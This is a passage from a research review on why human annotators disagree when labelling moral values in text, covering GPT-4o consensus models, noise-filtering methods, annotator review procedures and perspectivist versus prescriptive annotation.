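Epstein and colleagues used far more annotators than the Twitter, Reddit or ValueEval corpora did. They recruited 1,079 people in the United States, each of whom rated 30 posts from real feeds on X. This gave 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six people per post. Each annotation consists of 19 ratings from 0 to 6, one for each value in Schwartz's refined theory.

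The raters were trained and had to pass a short test on posts that clearly did or did not express certain values, but they still agreed very little. Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the 19 values in the same order for a post and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average correlation between two people who rated the same post was 0.201.

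This figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Most ratings are zero, and when two people each see one value in a post but choose different ones, the correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that 17 values are absent. If both see no values, the correlation is undefined, and the researchers had to leave out these cases of perfect agreement. The rating procedure may also have exaggerated the disagreement. People began with broad groups of values and opened only the groups they had marked, so one early "no" could set several ratings to zero. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise comparing the correlations only with each other.

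| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on the average ratings for 600 posts where people had agreed unusually well. The fine-tuned model then matched individuals' ratings about as well as the average rating from eight or more other people did.

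The personalised model adds information about the rater. All participants answered 25 extra questions, each about one value in one post. The researchers had chosen these questions from an earlier study because they divided people in different ways. A statistical model then combined a person's 25 answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings of a new post to predict how that person would rate it.

Personalisation accounts for only part of the improvement. The personalised model's correlation is 0.133 higher than the correlation between two people, but 0.093 of this gain was already achieved by the fine-tuned model, which makes the same prediction for everyone. The step that added the remaining 0.040 also involved training on thousands of individual ratings, which might have helped even without the 25 questions. The gains from personalisation were larger for men and for Republicans, which may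 mean that the consensus predictions had represented them less well.

Epstein and colleagues also used the same data to compare how far the fine-tuned model and individual people were from the consensus on the 0-to-6 scale. The model was off by 0.76 points on average and individual people by 1.11. The difference was largest for values people disagreed on. For humility, the model's average error was 0.97 and people's was 1.62, but for personal security, where people were close to the consensus anyway, the errors were almost equal at 0.40 and 0.41. A model that had only learned to stay near the average would show the same pattern.

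Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used 4,562 of these posts to test GPT-4o with instructions and two examples but no fine-tuning. Its average error was 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a person left out of the panel. They conclude that the model agrees with the consensus more than an individual does. Yet in the study by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o without fine-tuning agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. The two studies used different prompts and also measured different things. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues measured the distance from an average, where ratings near the middle of the scale tend to avoid large errors, while Epstein and colleagues measured whether the model put the values in the same order as a particular person.

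The comparison by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also gives the model a small advantage. They compared the model with the average of all the raters, but compared each person with the average of the other raters, which is noisier. If raters' errors are independent and each post has four raters, an additional person compared with the full average would be off by about 1.04 points instead of 1.07. This difference accounts for only about a quarter of the model's lead.

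### Why a shared average agrees with everyone

It sounds impressive that people agree with a model more than they agree with each other. In fact, any good estimate of an average will do this. Suppose that each person's rating has two parts:

rating = shared part + personal part

The shared part is what people in general see in a text. The personal part is everything else, including unusual readings, habits in using the scale and mistakes. We assume that the personal parts average to zero across people and are unrelated to each other and to the shared part. We also assume that their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, is the same for everyone.

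Write V for the variance of the shared part and W for the variance of the personal part, so that each person's ratings have variance V + W. Two people's ratings vary together only through the shared part, and the correlation between them is

r = V / (V + W)

Now take a model that predicts the shared part perfectly and knows nothing about individuals. Its predictions have variance V, and they too vary together with a person's ratings only through the shared part. Its correlation with each person is therefore

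V / √(V × (V + W)) = √(V / (V + W)) = √r

If two people's labels correlate at 0.20, this model's output correlates with each person's labels at about 0.45. The correlation with the model is more than twice as high because each person's labels include variation specific to that person, which the model's output does not.

A model can exceed the human level, r, without predicting the shared part of the ratings well. If its predictions correlate at c with the shared part, and its errors are unrelated to the personal parts, then it correlates with each person at c × √r. This exceeds r when c is greater than √r. With r at 0.20, the model needs a correlation with the shared part of just over 0.45, which means it accounts for only about a fifth of that part's variance. It might get that far by learning that posts about family usually receive high ratings for caring, without understanding what a particular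 post means.

On these assumptions, the personalised model's 0.334 is also below what a perfect model could reach without personalisation. The comparison is rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations, while Epstein and colleagues used ranks with many ties. The formula also predicts a correlation of about 0.33 between one person and the average of five others, but the study found 0.260 with panels of roughly that size. The limit for a model that ignores individuals is therefore probably lower than 0.45. The formula also fits yes-or-no labels less well, because a model that has to answer yes or no can't report an average.

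The assumption that personal parts are unrelated fails if raters fall into groups that read texts differently. Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to one group and 20 percent to another, any two members of the same group correlate at 0.30, and members of different groups don't correlate. The average correlation between two raters is then 0.20, about the same as in the study, and a perfect prediction of the overall average again correlates with individual raters at 0.45 on average.

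The average of 0.45 combines 0.53 for the larger group and 0.13 for the smaller one. Members of the smaller group agree with the model more than with a randomly chosen person (a correlation of only 0.06), but much less than with each other. The average over all raters doesn't show this low agreement, whereas a worst-off score based on the lowest fifth of raters would be 0.13.

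## Why annotators see different values in the same text

When only one of three annotators marks loyalty, she may have ticked the wrong box or noticed something the other two missed, and the data look the same either way. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, and prefers it to "disagreement", which suggests that the readings can't all be right. The term excludes mistakes, so a researcher still has to work out which minority labels it covers.

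### Six causes

A minority label can come from a mistake, a vague text, overlapping categories, a low threshold for marking anything, doubt about whose value counts, or a difference in background or moral outlook. *Agree to Disagree*, by Pretnar Žagar on the University of Helsinki's website, describes a small exercise in which several of these causes appeared. Researchers labelled each parliamentary speech about AI with up to three of 67 values. Only the Finnish and Slovenian sets, of 20 speeches each, had more than one annotator, and agreement was poor on nearly every measure.

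Some of the 67 values were near-synonyms, so one annotator could choose "compassion" where another chose "empathy". The annotators also had different thresholds for assigning a value. One assigned no values to 7 of 20 speeches, while another found values in most of those 7.

The annotators were also unsure whose values to label. In one speech, the British politician Kemi Badenoch said that many members of Parliament see driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but that people who hate driving would be glad to get the time back. Badenoch appeals to convenience and efficiency, while the members she describes care about independence. An annotator who labels only the speaker's values will disagree with one who labels every value in the passage, even if they both understand the passage in the same way.

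Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) had similar problems when they labelled 699 statements for *CIVICS*, on topics such as immigration and disability rights. For a call to fight new anti-LGBT legislation, two annotators chose only "anti-discrimination", and a third added "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". Some annotators wanted a matching keyword before they applied a label, while others applied every label that seemed relevant. After discussing the problem, the team decided to lean towards including all relevant labels. The third annotator's two minority labels were therefore consistent with the rule the team later adopted.

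Annotators could not label some CIVICS statements without the text that came before them. Similarly, a post that says only "after everything we did for them" could be about betrayal or unfairness, depending on who "they" are.

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from the Twitter corpus of labels that may reflect slips or the annotators' moral outlook. One annotator labelled the slogan "no justice, no peace" as degradation, which seems to be a slip because the slogan has no obvious connection to degradation. Another tweet welcomed the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray in Baltimore and asked who the thugs were now. Mokhberian and colleagues think that its labels depend on whether the annotators supported the police. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence about what these annotators thought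 of the police.

Labels alone are often not enough to tell why annotators disagreed. Falk and Lapesa discuss a tweet saying that Donald Trump needs reminding of respect and integrity, and that a leader needs humility and compassion. Two annotators marked care and one marked fairness. The annotator who chose fairness may think of respect as a matter of fairness, may have a particular view of Trump, or may have skipped the tweet's second sentence.

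### How much depends on the text

Falk and Lapesa tested whether features of a text predict how much its annotators disagree. For each value, they calculated the entropy of the annotators' answers, which is zero if everyone agrees and highest if the annotators split evenly. They averaged the entropy over all the values and used regression to predict the average from the text's features. The table gives the percentage of the variance in disagreement that each group of features explains.

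| Features | Twitter | Reddit | ValueEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, such as length and readability | 10.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Emotion and sentiment | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Names and value-laden words | 2.7 | 1.6 | none |
| Irony, sarcasm and storytelling | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Total | 18.0 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

Text complexity mattered most in all three corpora, and annotators tended to disagree more about texts with more sentences. In the tweets and Reddit comments, they disagreed more about ironic texts and less about texts that told stories, perhaps because stories make the moral point explicit. Names of people, places and organizations were associated with less disagreement on Twitter but more on Reddit. Falk and Lapesa suggest that a name often dominates a short tweet and makes its moral point easy to see, but they don't test this.

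They also suggest reasons for the large differences between the corpora. Tweets have little context and many references that readers have to recognize. Reddit had fewer annotators, who could also use the "thin morality" label for weak signals. The ValueEval arguments are better written, and their annotators had stricter instructions. The corpora differ in all these ways at once, so the regression can't show which differences matter.

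The unexplained 82 percent on Twitter can't all be attributed to the annotators' values, because it also includes slips, different thresholds and any features of the text that Falk and Lapesa didn't measure or that their software measured badly. They had no information about the annotators' backgrounds or beliefs.

Some of the disagreement also comes from chance in who was on the panel. Suppose that for half of the texts, 10 percent of people would mark a given value, and for the other half, 30 percent would. Panels of three will disagree on 27 percent of the texts in the first half and 63 percent in the second. Knowing which half each text belongs to would still explain only 13 percent of the variance in whether a panel disagrees. Averaging over several values, as Falk and Lapesa did, reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it.

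The explained 18 percent may not be due entirely to the text either. Different clusters of annotators labelled different topics in the Twitter corpus, so the apparent effect of a feature common in one topic may partly reflect the habits of the people who labelled that topic.

### How experience changes what annotators detect

Annotators who know a project well may find things that newcomers miss. Two students and three experts labelled the same 150 passages for *The Moralization Corpus*, using the same detailed instructions. The students, who had a few months' experience, found moralizing in 23 and 24 percent of the passages. The experts, who had more than a year's experience, found it in 38 percent on average.

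The paper attributes the difference to the project's definition of moralization, which is broader than the everyday one and which annotators learn over time. If so, the students were applying a narrower concept rather than being careless. A majority vote among three students and two experts would then have put many of the experts' labels in the minority. Even the experts marked fewer passages as moralizing than the final corpus, where about half have that label.

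Another stage of the project provides better evidence of oversights. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently sorted the passages into moralizing and neutral, with a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three experts later reviewed the test-set passages labeled neutral and found 278 more moralizations. Both original annotators had probably missed many of these. So when only one person marks a value, the rest of the panel may have overlooked it. But the review covered only passages labeled neutral, so it could not find any that were wrongly labeled moralizing.

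### Whether moral outlook predicts labels

The largest study of annotators' own values is about offensiveness. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, each of whom rated 40 social media comments on a five-point scale. The participants then filled in a questionnaire that measured how much they cared about six moral foundations.

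Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in offensiveness ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for the eight world regions in the study. People who scored higher on care and purity also tended to find comments more offensive. Ratings were 0.14 points higher for someone whose care score was one point above their country's average, and 0.05 points higher for the same difference in purity.

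The 39.5 percent figure doesn't support Davani and colleagues' conclusion that moral values matter far more than geography, because it includes every lasting difference between people, such as how readily they use the top of the scale. The effect of care itself is small. Ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 points, so even if care scores had a standard deviation of one point, they would account for only about 1 percent of the variance. Davani and colleagues also stress that a person's own care score had a statistically significant effect while the country's average did not. But the estimated effect of the country average was larger (0.27), and with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

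In another analysis of the same ratings, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, sorted participants with similar moral profiles into six groups and compared agreement within each group to agreement with everyone else. In one group, whose members put little weight on purity, agreement was 46 percent higher within the group than with outsiders. It was about the same in four other groups and lower in the last. Grouping people by region gave more consistent results, with higher agreement within the group for seven of the eight regions, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

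Davani and colleagues let participants answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers can't tell whether the reader or the text caused the problem. An annotator without this option has to guess or leave the value unmarked, and the resulting label can't be distinguished from one given by someone who understood the text. But misunderstanding the task can't explain all the regional differences, since they remained among participants who had received a definition of "extremely offensive".

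Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026), in *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, found much stronger group differences. They recruited Americans who identified as committed Christians, conservatives, liberals or ecologically conscious, and showed them neutrally worded sentences about 212 controversial topics, such as "(S)he consumes pornography". Participants imagined overhearing each sentence said about a friend who shared their values. Of 2,532 sentences, 1,339 offended a majority in at least one group, but only 152 offended a majority in every group.

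These majorities were fairly stable. For 200 of the sentences, Wiegand and colleagues recruited a new panel of five from each group, and the new majority labels matched the original ones with a kappa of at least 0.61. A label that looks like an outlier in a mixed panel may therefore be the usual answer in the annotator's own group. But they deliberately chose topics that divide the groups, so their figures don't show how often this happens with ordinary text.

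It is unclear how far these results apply to value detection. An offensiveness rating partly measures the annotator's own reaction, but someone who labels values is supposed to set that reaction aside. A liberal and a conservative can both see that a post appeals to purity, even if it moves only one of them. But annotators may still draw on their own morals to interpret a text. The Twitter corpus has too few psychological profiles of its annotators to settle this.

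### Treating disagreement as noise

Mokhberian and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to remove bad labels before training a classifier. This is reasonable in principle, since careless labels don't help a classifier that gives one answer per text and may make it less accurate. They used two measures to find such labels.

Their version of entropy applies to a whole text:

entropy = −Σ P log P

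P is a label's share of all the marks the text received, and the sum runs over the labels. One tweet about Freddie Gray's injuries and death received ten marks: two each for harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral, and one each for authority and subversion. Using natural logarithms, its entropy is 1.75, out of a maximum of 2.40 for the corpus's 11 labels. Removing the highest-entropy texts would probably remove this tweet, although Mokhberian and colleagues themselves describe it as containing several moral dimensions.

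This measure does not distinguish disagreement between annotators from a text having more than one value. If three annotators all mark both care and fairness, they agree completely, but each label has half the marks and the entropy is 0.69. The entropy is the same if two annotators mark only care and two mark only fairness. The measure can also miss disagreement in the Reddit data, because Mokhberian and colleagues kept only the labels for the main foundations. If one annotator marks loyalty and the others answer "non-moral", only the loyalty label remains, and the comment seems to have an entropy of zero, as if everyone agreed.

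The other measure, the silhouette coefficient, applies to a single mark by a single annotator. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the text's average distance from the other texts with the same label, and b is its average distance from the texts with whichever other label is closest. If someone marks purity in a text that mostly resembles texts about harm, a might be 0.9 and b 0.6, which gives −0.33. Marks with low scores are removed, while other marks on the same text can stay. This should catch many slips, such as a misplaced "degradation". But it will also catch an annotator who correctly sees an unusual value in a familiar kind of text.

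Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette scores improved classification on the Twitter, Reddit and news data. Removing high-entropy texts produced a clear improvement only on the Twitter data. In the news data, each annotator looked for one randomly assigned foundation per article, so different labels on the same passage did not necessarily mean the annotators disagreed.

However, Mokhberian and colleagues removed the noisy data before splitting the rest into training and test sets, so they filtered the test data too. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because the classifier may have learned more from cleaner examples or may have had an easier test. They also tried removing the same amount of data at random, but this comparison only rules out an effect of dataset size.

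Filtering probably makes the test easier. The gold label was the most common label for each text, with ties broken at random. High-entropy texts often have ties, and no classifier can reliably predict a random choice, so removing these texts should raise scores. Removing annotations that don't fit a language model's measure of text similarity also leaves gold labels that are easier for another language model to predict. To show that filtering improves training, the researchers would have to filter only the training data and test on the unfiltered data.

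Mokhberian and colleagues warn that filtering could remove the labels of particular demographic groups, and they suggest giving priority to keeping labels from minorities. But neither of their measures accounts for who assigned a label or whether that person labels similar texts the same way.

### Separating slips from stable readings

Researchers can test a minority label by showing the same annotator the text again. Suppose half of all minority labels are slips, which annotators would repeat 5 percent of the time, and the other half are considered readings, which they would repeat 90 percent of the time. A repeated label then has about a 95 percent chance of being a considered reading, and an unrepeated one has about a 10 percent chance. The test only detects carelessness, though, because someone who has misunderstood a category will probably make the same mistake again.

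Considered readings may also be much less stable than this. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return", then repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed fairly similar, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement.

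The changes also followed a pattern in two of the myths, where the expert often used the same function one step earlier or later than before. This evidence comes from one reader doing an unusual task, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern. Still, if careful annotators repeat only half of their labels, a label that only one annotator gave and did not repeat has a 34 percent chance of being a considered reading, under the same assumptions as before.

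Asking annotators for reasons gives more information. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs made the second one true, false or neither. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

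Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators review the reasons that they and others had given for their labels. Annotators accepted 88.6 percent of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8 percent of the reasons. The study counts a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15 percent) were errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the labels that annotators had rejected themselves were removed, and to 0.69 when only the labels that their peers accepted were kept. Some of that last increase is automatic, since dropping labels that other people reject raises agreement whether or not those people are right.

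Minority labels were more likely to be errors, but most were not. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors. For the other 58, at least one person who had given the label stood by it. These texts came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

Self-review and peer review can also give opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other annotators accepted the reason. The annotator seems to have been right to reject it, but people who have just read everyone else's reasons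 may also give up a good reading because nobody shares it.

If annotators disagreed only because of random slips, knowing who labeled a text would not help predict its label. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found patterns in how individual annotators labeled the VariErr data. For example, one chose "neither" most often and another chose "false" most often. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that some annotators were consistently stricter in judging other people's labels, and that certain pairs tended to accept or reject each other's. It concludes that most of the disagreement is systematic, not random. With only four annotators, this is weak evidence about people in general. An annotator's labels could also be predictable because of a consistent misunderstanding rather than a sound reading.

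### Which tests exist for moral value data

The best evidence on moral values comes from the test of predictability. Ren and colleagues (see the previous section) predicted labels in the Twitter corpus much better when their model was given the annotator's identity, although some of the gain may come from which topics each person labelled.

Review by other people is less well developed. After agreeing on definitions, the CIVICS annotators revised their own labels. They still disagreed on 156 of the 699 statements. After they discussed those, all three annotators of a statement gave exactly the same labels for 638 of the 699. Many differences could therefore be resolved, but it is unclear how many were slips, because some annotators may have changed a sound label to fit the new definitions.

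Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, used language models to review the labels in several datasets, including the Reddit corpus. They gave a model a text with its label as an example, then asked it to label the same text. If the model didn't repeat the label, they treated it as unreasonable. The models mostly repeated individual annotators' labels, at similar rates for each annotator, and repeated random labels less often. They also repeated combined labels less often than individual ones, which suggests that combining annotators' answers can produce a set of values that makes less sense than any one person's.

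This doesn't show that the method protects minority labels. Most of an annotator's labels probably match the majority, so a model could accept nearly all of them while rejecting the few that differ from it. Chochlakis et al. also checked the models' decisions against human judgement only for emotion labels, using six male colleagues aged 20 to 28. On the Reddit corpus, some of the smaller models hardly distinguished real labels from random ones.

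Nobody appears to have published a full version of the VariErr procedure for moral values, or to have measured how often annotators of the main corpora give the same answer when they label a text twice. Measuring this consistency would take fairly little work, since the original annotators would only need to relabel a few hundred texts.

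## Whether a minority label can be correct

An annotator who gives a text the same label twice, for the same reason, probably didn't choose it by accident, but the label could still be wrong. A minority label is easiest to defend when the text has one right answer that the rest of the panel missed. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) point out in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* that most raters can be wrong about difficult material, and that the real experts may be a minority. Condorcet's theorem doesn't favour the majority in such cases.

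Minority labels are harder to judge when annotators disagree even though none of them has overlooked anything. Researchers defend such labels by arguing that a text can support several readings, that people hold different values, or that a label records what its annotator perceived. These arguments often appear together but have different premises, and the one about values proves much less than the other two.

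### Texts that support more than one reading

Short texts leave gaps that readers can reasonably interpret in different ways, so two annotators can choose different labels without either misreading the text.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) reports that annotators disagreed even about medical texts. One sentence said that a shortage of antibiotics during the Second World War led people to use DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Annotators disagreed about how the sentence relates antibiotics to typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, but the sentence does not say so. Annotators all agreed when another sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, so the disagreement about the DDT sentence probably came from its wording and not from careless annotators.

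Labels for different values need not conflict, because a text can express several values. "Present" and "absent" are harder to reconcile when they apply to the same value. In the post about the factory owner who accepted a town's subsidies and then moved the jobs abroad, Ana marked loyalty and Ben did not. If "present" means that a reasonable reader could find loyalty in the post, Ana may be right, and if she is, Ben missed it. If each label is only a record of one reasonable reading, both can be right, but a researcher can't tell from either one what the single gold label should be.

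On either interpretation, the text has to support the reading, so the argument doesn't imply that a label is correct merely because somebody gave it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* says that researchers still need a theory of what separates an error from a hard case. It also mentions Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm's suggestion that "acceptable" may be a more useful standard than "right" where no real ground truth exists.

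The author's intention may settle which reading is correct if a researcher wants to know what authors value, but annotators rarely know who wrote a text or what the writer meant. Appealing to intention also doesn't favor the majority label. If the author of the factory post meant to accuse the owner of betraying the town, Ana is right and her two colleagues are wrong. If the author only meant that the council had wasted public money, Ana and Ben may both be wrong.

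### Why plural values do not imply plural readings

Homayounirad and colleagues argue that people naturally disagree about the values behind an argument because valuing is subjective, citing the philosophers J. L. Mackie and Barry Stroud. They also cite John Kekes, a defender of value pluralism, for the view that moral disagreements can reflect legitimate differences between moral frameworks rather than errors.

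Mackie argued that there are no objective values, so nothing in the world makes loyalty good or cruelty wrong. Stroud discussed the same idea more critically. Kekes held that there are many conflicting values and that none always outweighs the rest, so reasonable people can rank them differently.

These are claims about what is good and how much it matters, whereas a value label is about what a text expresses. Even if loyalty has no objective worth, a post urging people to stand with the troops expresses loyalty, just as a hymn expresses faith whether or not God exists. An annotator who ranks loyalty first and one who ranks it last can both see it in that post. Two annotators with identical values can still disagree about the factory post if only one of them thinks the subsidies created an obligation.

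Mackie himself said that evaluation can be objective once people have fixed the standards, and gave grading apples and judging sheepdog trials as examples. A detailed coding guide is a standard of this kind, so someone can accept Mackie's whole position and still believe that many value labels are right or wrong. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a study of the values that language models express, likewise distinguishes recognising a value from preferring it. A text can mention power, for example, in order to oppose it.

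The argument from plural values to plural readings also requires that annotators' own values influence what they see in a text. Epstein and colleagues found some evidence that they do. For 8 of 19 values, how strongly a person held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post. They suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. The analysis accounted for the person's other values, so a general habit of giving high ratings probably does not explain the result.

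The eight values, however, include personal security, dominance and resources, on which individual ratings were closest to the consensus, but not humility, caring or dependability, on which they were furthest from it. People's attachment to the value in question therefore does not seem to cause most of the disagreement in that study.

Projection can explain a label without justifying it. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts made a similar mistake with a sentence about the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. They labelled the relationship as causal because they knew that one causes the other, although the sentence states only that the two are related. An ambitious annotator who sees achievement everywhere may likewise be reading it into the text.

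Pluralism is more relevant when people understand a value differently. Suppose a post says that those who work hardest should earn the most. An annotator who thinks of fairness as proportional reward will mark fairness, while one who thinks of it as equality may not. Both labels can be reasonable if the instructions don't define fairness. But the disagreement then comes from an ambiguous category, and a researcher can remove the ambiguity by defining it. The Reddit corpus, for example, splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

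### Labels as reports of what readers perceive

A researcher may want to know what readers perceive in a text rather than what it "really" expresses. In that case, if an annotator understands the question and answers it honestly, the answer is correct information about that annotator. Epstein and colleagues take roughly this position when they say people can validly disagree about whether the post about invisible disabilities expresses humility.

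The most secure defence of a minority label is that it reports only what the annotator saw in the post. Ana's "yes" and Carla's "no" can then both be true, because they describe different people's readings. But this defence also establishes the least about the text. Ana's label "loyalty" shows only that she saw loyalty in the post, and a reader who wants to know whether she had good grounds for it has to return to the wording.

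Even if every sincere report is accepted, a label can still be wrong, because annotators can click the wrong box, skim the text, misunderstand the category or answer without reading. Aroyo and Welty reject the idea of a single truth but still look for unreliable workers. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalized for being given a confusing batch. They then look for workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with any other individual. They report that these measures are more than 90 percent effective at identifying low-quality workers. However, the measures would not distinguish a careful annotator whose readings nobody else shares from a careless one.

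*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) discusses a check that avoids this problem by including a few items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them. Someone who fails these items is probably not paying attention, however they label the difficult ones. Epstein and colleagues screened participants with four such posts but required only two correct answers. If each post required a yes or no, someone who guessed would pass 69 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement in their data may therefore come from people who had not understood the task, although participants also had to complete a training exercise and pass two attention checks.

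At least for a single text, one vote in three is no evidence that a wider minority shares the reading. If the three annotators are a random sample of readers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of readers who see the value runs from about 1 to 91 percent. Even with 5 votes out of 15, it runs from 12 to 62 percent. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall pattern of answers stopped changing at about 15 workers per sentence, but they plot totals over 30 sentences, and a reliable figure for each sentence would take more people.

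The majority label has the same weakness. If every share of readers who would say "yes" was equally likely beforehand, one "yes" and two "no" answers leave a 31 percent chance that most readers would say "yes". The chance is smaller for a rare value, but a panel of three is still too small to show what most people see. The objection therefore applies to any claim about how common a reading is, including claims based on the majority label. It does not affect the claim that the text supports Ana's reading, which could be true even if nobody else had thought of it.

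### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should treat differences between annotators as information rather than automatically remove them as noise. Aroyo and Welty gave an early defence of it. Their list of annotation myths includes the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad.

They also make the much stronger claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely related to agreement. Perspectivism does not depend on this claim, which would weaken the case for minority labels. If truth depends on agreement, a label that only one of 15 people chose has very little truth, however good that person's reason for choosing it.

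Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many people's judgements but may still combine them into one label, by a vote or after a discussion. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels when they train and test a classifier. The majority labels in the Twitter corpus could count as weakly perspectivist, since several people judged each tweet. Only the strong version lets a minority label affect a classifier's score after the vote.

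One of their reasons for doubting majority labels is that these can represent the raters poorly. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority more than 89 percent of the time. But this would also happen if the majority were almost always right. If each of 13 radiologists is right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.9 percent of the time, but each radiologist agrees with it only about 85 percent of the time. The study shows that every radiologist sometimes differs from the majority, which is a problem for measuring opinions but may be an advantage in diagnosing disease.

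Fleisig and colleagues argue more convincingly that researchers confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the group average is statistically biased if the average counts as the truth, but isn't necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a post is about may know more about its context than the rest of the panel, in which case the average may be the prejudiced judgement. Lone annotators don't always have such knowledge, but their distance from the average isn't evidence that they lack it.

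The position now has considerable support. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed data annotation research presented at seven major conferences from 2020 to 2025 and criticised the "consensus trap", their term for treating human disagreement as technical noise in annotation. They trace this practice to a mistaken belief in a single ground truth. However, a project can have good reasons to define a single ground truth for its own purposes.

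### Inviting opinions or applying one standard

*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* treats ground truth as the result of decisions about which problem to solve. On this view, nobody can say whether a minority label is correct without knowing what the researchers asked the annotators to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one standard that the researchers have written into the guidelines.

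They tested the difference by dividing 60 annotators into three equal groups, each of which labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

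Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but a short definition did not. Annotators who had only the definition seem to have relied on their own views, even though the question was about criteria. A value-labelling project that gives only a one-line definition of each value may therefore be collecting opinions by accident.

Whether Ana's loyalty label is correct depends on what the project asks annotators to do. If a descriptive project asks each annotator, "Do you see loyalty in this post?", Ana's answer records one reader's perception, and changing it would make the data less accurate. A prescriptive project might instead tell annotators to mark loyalty only if the text says that a person belongs to the group they help or abandon. The post does not say that the factory owner belongs to the town, so Ana's label would be an error under that rule, even if Ben and Carla had chosen it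 too.

If the guideline said that loyalty also covers obligations to people who have helped you, Ana would have applied it correctly and the other two would have missed something. Röttger and colleagues call disagreement in prescriptive annotation a "call to action" because it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Researchers have to read the text to find out which, because they can't tell from the vote.

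In a prescriptive project, the codebook fixes the right answer for the cases it covers, but that answer can match the minority label as easily as the majority label. A codebook also never covers every case. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and annotators must use their own judgement where the guidelines don't settle a case.

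A precise rule can also produce a bad answer. Aroyo and Welty describe a fact-extraction project whose guidelines required annotators to assume that geographic relations don't change. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. Under the guidelines, the correct label placed her in the capital, although the sentence suggests that she had left. Annotators who followed the rule would all agree, and only an annotator who ignored it would label the sentence properly. Aroyo and Welty conclude that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality. That seems too sweeping, since a good guideline can correct a misunderstanding, but higher agreement alone does not show that it has.

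Most projects do not record which guideline led an annotator to a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report the guideline along with the label. A researcher could then see whether Ana relied on a rule about obligations, misread a rule about groups or found no rule that applied.

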